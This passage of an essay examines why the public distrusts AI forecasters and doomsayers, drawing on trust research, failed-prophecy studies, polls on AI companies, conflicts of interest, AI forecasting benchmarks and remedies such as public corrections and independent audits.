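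Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for facts in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust very little. A verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more, but still only slightly.

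These experiments support publishing forecasts as numbers. They don't show that audiences will accept a forecast of a 20% chance of human extinction as readily as one of a 70% chance of a home win. People have seen many games and know roughly what a 70% chance of winning means, but they have no experience to compare with a forecast of extinction.

### Competence, honesty and goodwill

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) divides trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. A person can have one without the others. A car mechanic, for example, may be skilled but dishonest, or honest but indifferent to whether you can afford the repair.

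People rate scientists in general higher on competence than on honesty or concern for others. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries* (2025). They found that 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, while 57% thought most scientists were honest and 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing.

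A record of correct predictions can only partly overcome distrust of a forecaster, because it shows competence but not honesty. Listeners may still suspect an AI company of exaggerating to raise money, and its forecasters' obvious competence may make them more suspicious.

### After a failed prophecy

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was for decades the standard account of what believers do when a prediction fails. The three and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago woman who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer to rescue her followers beforehand. Neither came, and according to the book, the committed believers then became more eager to win converts, because new believers would ease the discomfort of having been wrong. The book became a famous illustration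 of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been looking for converts well before the date. Martin recanted after the date passed, and the group soon broke up. The observers had interfered, including by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. He later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

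Other evidence had already cast doubt on how general the pattern was. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a church whose members spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The members came out still believing but did not start seeking converts. So critics of the Singularity movement have little basis for predicting that its members will become more fervent each time a date passes. Some groups keep the belief and others drop it. *AI 2027* paid its critics and moved its date.

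These studies are about believers, but a forecaster's reputation also depends on outsiders. The best evidence on outsiders comes from weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people. The areas may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that false alarms lead some people to ignore later warnings that are correct.

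### Whom the public trusts about AI

Answers to questions about AI are sensitive to wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five good American surveys. All five found more negative than positive views. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

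Trust in the people who run AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 24% of American adults had some or a lot of trust in them, and 74% had little or none. In a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 people, a majority distrusted each of the nine leaders it named. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), distrust ranged from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reported the same distrust among young people, and Gallup found that young American adults had become more sceptical of how businesses use AI.

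The distrust is not worldwide. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that seven of ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over the past year, but trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market it tracked, especially outside English-speaking countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes people in Southeast Asia as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people viewed AI firms negatively, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

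People have more confidence in universities than in governments or companies to develop and use AI, according to a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) ran for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. But a team at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because the public worried about unintended consequences.

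There is little evidence about trust in campaigners. The 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer found that 58% of people across 28 countries trusted non-governmental organisations, compared with 62% for business, but most such organisations have nothing to do with AI. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir et al., 2013) found in a set of experiments that people saw typical environmentalists and feminists as eccentric and militant, and were less willing to do what such activists recommended.

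People can worry about AI without trusting anyone who warns about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Morning Consult found that more people worried about misinformation, jobs and privacy than about risks to civilisation. Both can be true because someone can say yes to a direct question about extinction and still worry more about losing a job. Even when Quinnipiac asked only about harm to humanity, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

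### Warnings from people who profit

The technology critic Paris Marx has called AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms. A warning that a product might end the world does imply that the product is powerful, which could attract investors and customers.

People usually trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) showed this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. An AI company's warning is hard to classify this way. It is against the company's interest if it leads to strict laws or frightens customers, but in its interest if it impresses investors or leads to rules that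 smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

People don't always discount advice enough, even when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough, and did worse than people who had heard no disclosure.

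No experiment has settled how much the public discounts AI companies' warnings. In the poll that Euronews reported, around 75% of respondents distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has warned about AI more than most chief executives. About as many distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet. So Amodei's warnings don't seem to have earned him much extra trust, though respondents may have known little about either man.

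If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. It is more useful to look for people whose incentives differ. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. He didn't know that OpenAI would later drop the condition. Both decisions make advertising a poor explanation for the men's forecasts, though they don't show that the forecasts are right.

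Professional interest can also make people easier to reassure. In a 2024 Pew survey of AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may know more about what precautions their companies take, or they may not want to think badly of their employers.

### Why calm people sound insincere

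The opposite suspicion is that people who predict disaster don't believe it themselves. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The next day, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) asked why people who predict disaster have so much trouble convincing others that they are sincere.

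Wennerberg quoted two safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris saw "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year AI would make normal life impossible for his readers, by killing or enslaving them or through side effects such as a major war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger wrote as if this were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris had obscured his point with dry qualifications. Wennerberg wrote that if he expected an apocalypse himself, he "wouldn't be making pretty charts about it!" Few people doubt the sincerity of Stop AI, by contrast, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

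Wennerberg accepts that the researchers mean what they say. He thinks they have trained themselves to keep cool heads, and that they also enjoy, without admitting it, imagining themselves in a glorious battle. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is open to the same objection as Horgan's remarks about escapism.

Listeners use emotion to judge sincerity. Faye Nitschke and colleagues (2019) combined 20 studies, with 3,128 participants, of how people judge women who report a rape, and found that people believed distressed women more than calm ones. But demeanour is a poor test of honesty. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

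Calm is also less strange when the risk is spread over time. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year if it stays constant. That is close to an American man's annual risk of dying at around sixty, and most men that age are not frantic. The comparison is imperfect because they don't expect everyone they love to die with them. It also doesn't explain calm about Shlegeris's figure of 20% within a year, though even that leaves an 80% chance that people will still have ordinary expenses, such as rent, next year.

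Feelings don't follow probabilities closely. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, reviewed evidence that fear responds more to how vivid and near a danger seems than to how likely it is. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described this happening "for the first time" in 2026. The community also teaches composure. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recalls earlier advice not to act rashly or alone, but also describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone within a decade or two. That is good advice given the violence at the edge of the rationalist community, even if it makes people sound cold.

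Showing alarm can also damage a forecaster's credibility. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, a writer who had come to see catastrophe as inevitable describes seizing the microphone at a university talk and making his colleagues think he was "a loon". Forecasters can therefore seem insincere when calm and unbalanced when upset, so changing their tone is unlikely to make people trust them.

Behaviour is more convincing. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns and found that volunteer organisers who had installed panels themselves recruited 63% more of their neighbours than organisers who had not. Wennerberg makes a similar point when he asks why the AI Futures Project prefers a slower route to superhuman AI over stopping altogether. The group answers that a complete stop is unrealistic, and it did call for an urgent pause or slowdown.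 Hubinger's job at Anthropic is harder for outsiders to interpret, because a sincere person might work on safety there to reduce the danger, but the company also builds the technology.

### AI systems as forecasters

An accurate AI forecaster might seem to avoid both problems, since software has no salary to protect and no nerves to control. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with top human forecasters on the institute's own test, which gives 100 points for perfect foresight and 50 for answering 50% to everything. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.10 for the first two groups and 0.14 for ordinary people.

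One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that many of the questions are unlike those the company's clients ask. Clients want to know about new crises with little data, rather than whether Messi outscored Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can look up. The company also suspects that some systems mainly copy prediction-market prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this dispute, but its objections are specific enough to check.

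Direct contests avoid the problem of old questions. The forecasting site Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* put the gap at 1.25 points in early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 by the summer, which is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

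*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places and an AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions. By late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the opinion he had published a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with the company whose system came third, but the tournament results are public. They are better evidence than tests on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes such tests as unreliable because the answers can leak into what the AI has read.

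AI forecasting systems are weakest at predicting AI progress, the subject of this dispute. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, shortly before it did. AI systems have also done worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Governments need answers to these questions most.

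People may also ignore an accurate forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The difference may depend on whether people have seen the algorithm fail, and a forecaster that gives probabilities will often appear to fail. AI forecasts about AI would also raise the question of conflicts of interest again, since the companies that own the leading models would profit more from some answers than from others.

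### What raises trust and what raises accuracy

| Remedy | Effect on trust | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published probabilities | Little or no loss, and sometimes a gain | Good, if someone scores them |
| Resolution rules | Hardly tested | Good, because they make scoring possible |
| Bets | Indirect evidence of a gain | Plausible |
| Public corrections | A gain in perceived honesty, sometimes a loss in perceived competence | Good |
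| Outside evaluators | People want them, but a gain is unproven | Good, if the evaluator is independent |
| AI forecasters | Mixed | Good on ordinary questions, poor on AI progress |

The best evidence on trust comes from studies of public corrections. *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek, 2016) describes a survey of 4,786 American adults about scientists whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. People's opinion of a scientist depended more on how the scientist responded than on whether the original result was true. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2016) found that when a science blogger admitted a flaw in his own work, readers thought him more honest and well-meaning but less expert. Muehlhauser's admission that the Singularity Institute had lacked basic management probably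 had both effects.

Probabilities and resolution rules do more for accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a tournament that ran for several years. Without numerical forecasts and clear rules, nobody could have measured the improvement. Taking part in a tournament may also make people more open-minded. Harford cites work by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

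A bet shows that a forecaster is willing to lose something, as Kurzweil and Kapor both were, and the solar panel study suggests that audiences respect this. But both men were rich, so their stake was a small sacrifice, and bets don't help with forecasts of extinction.

The public wants outside checks on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, though only 36% in the poll that Euronews reported wanted an independent expert body to set the rules. Supporting a check doesn't mean trusting a company that has passed it. Whether the check works depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the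 auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.
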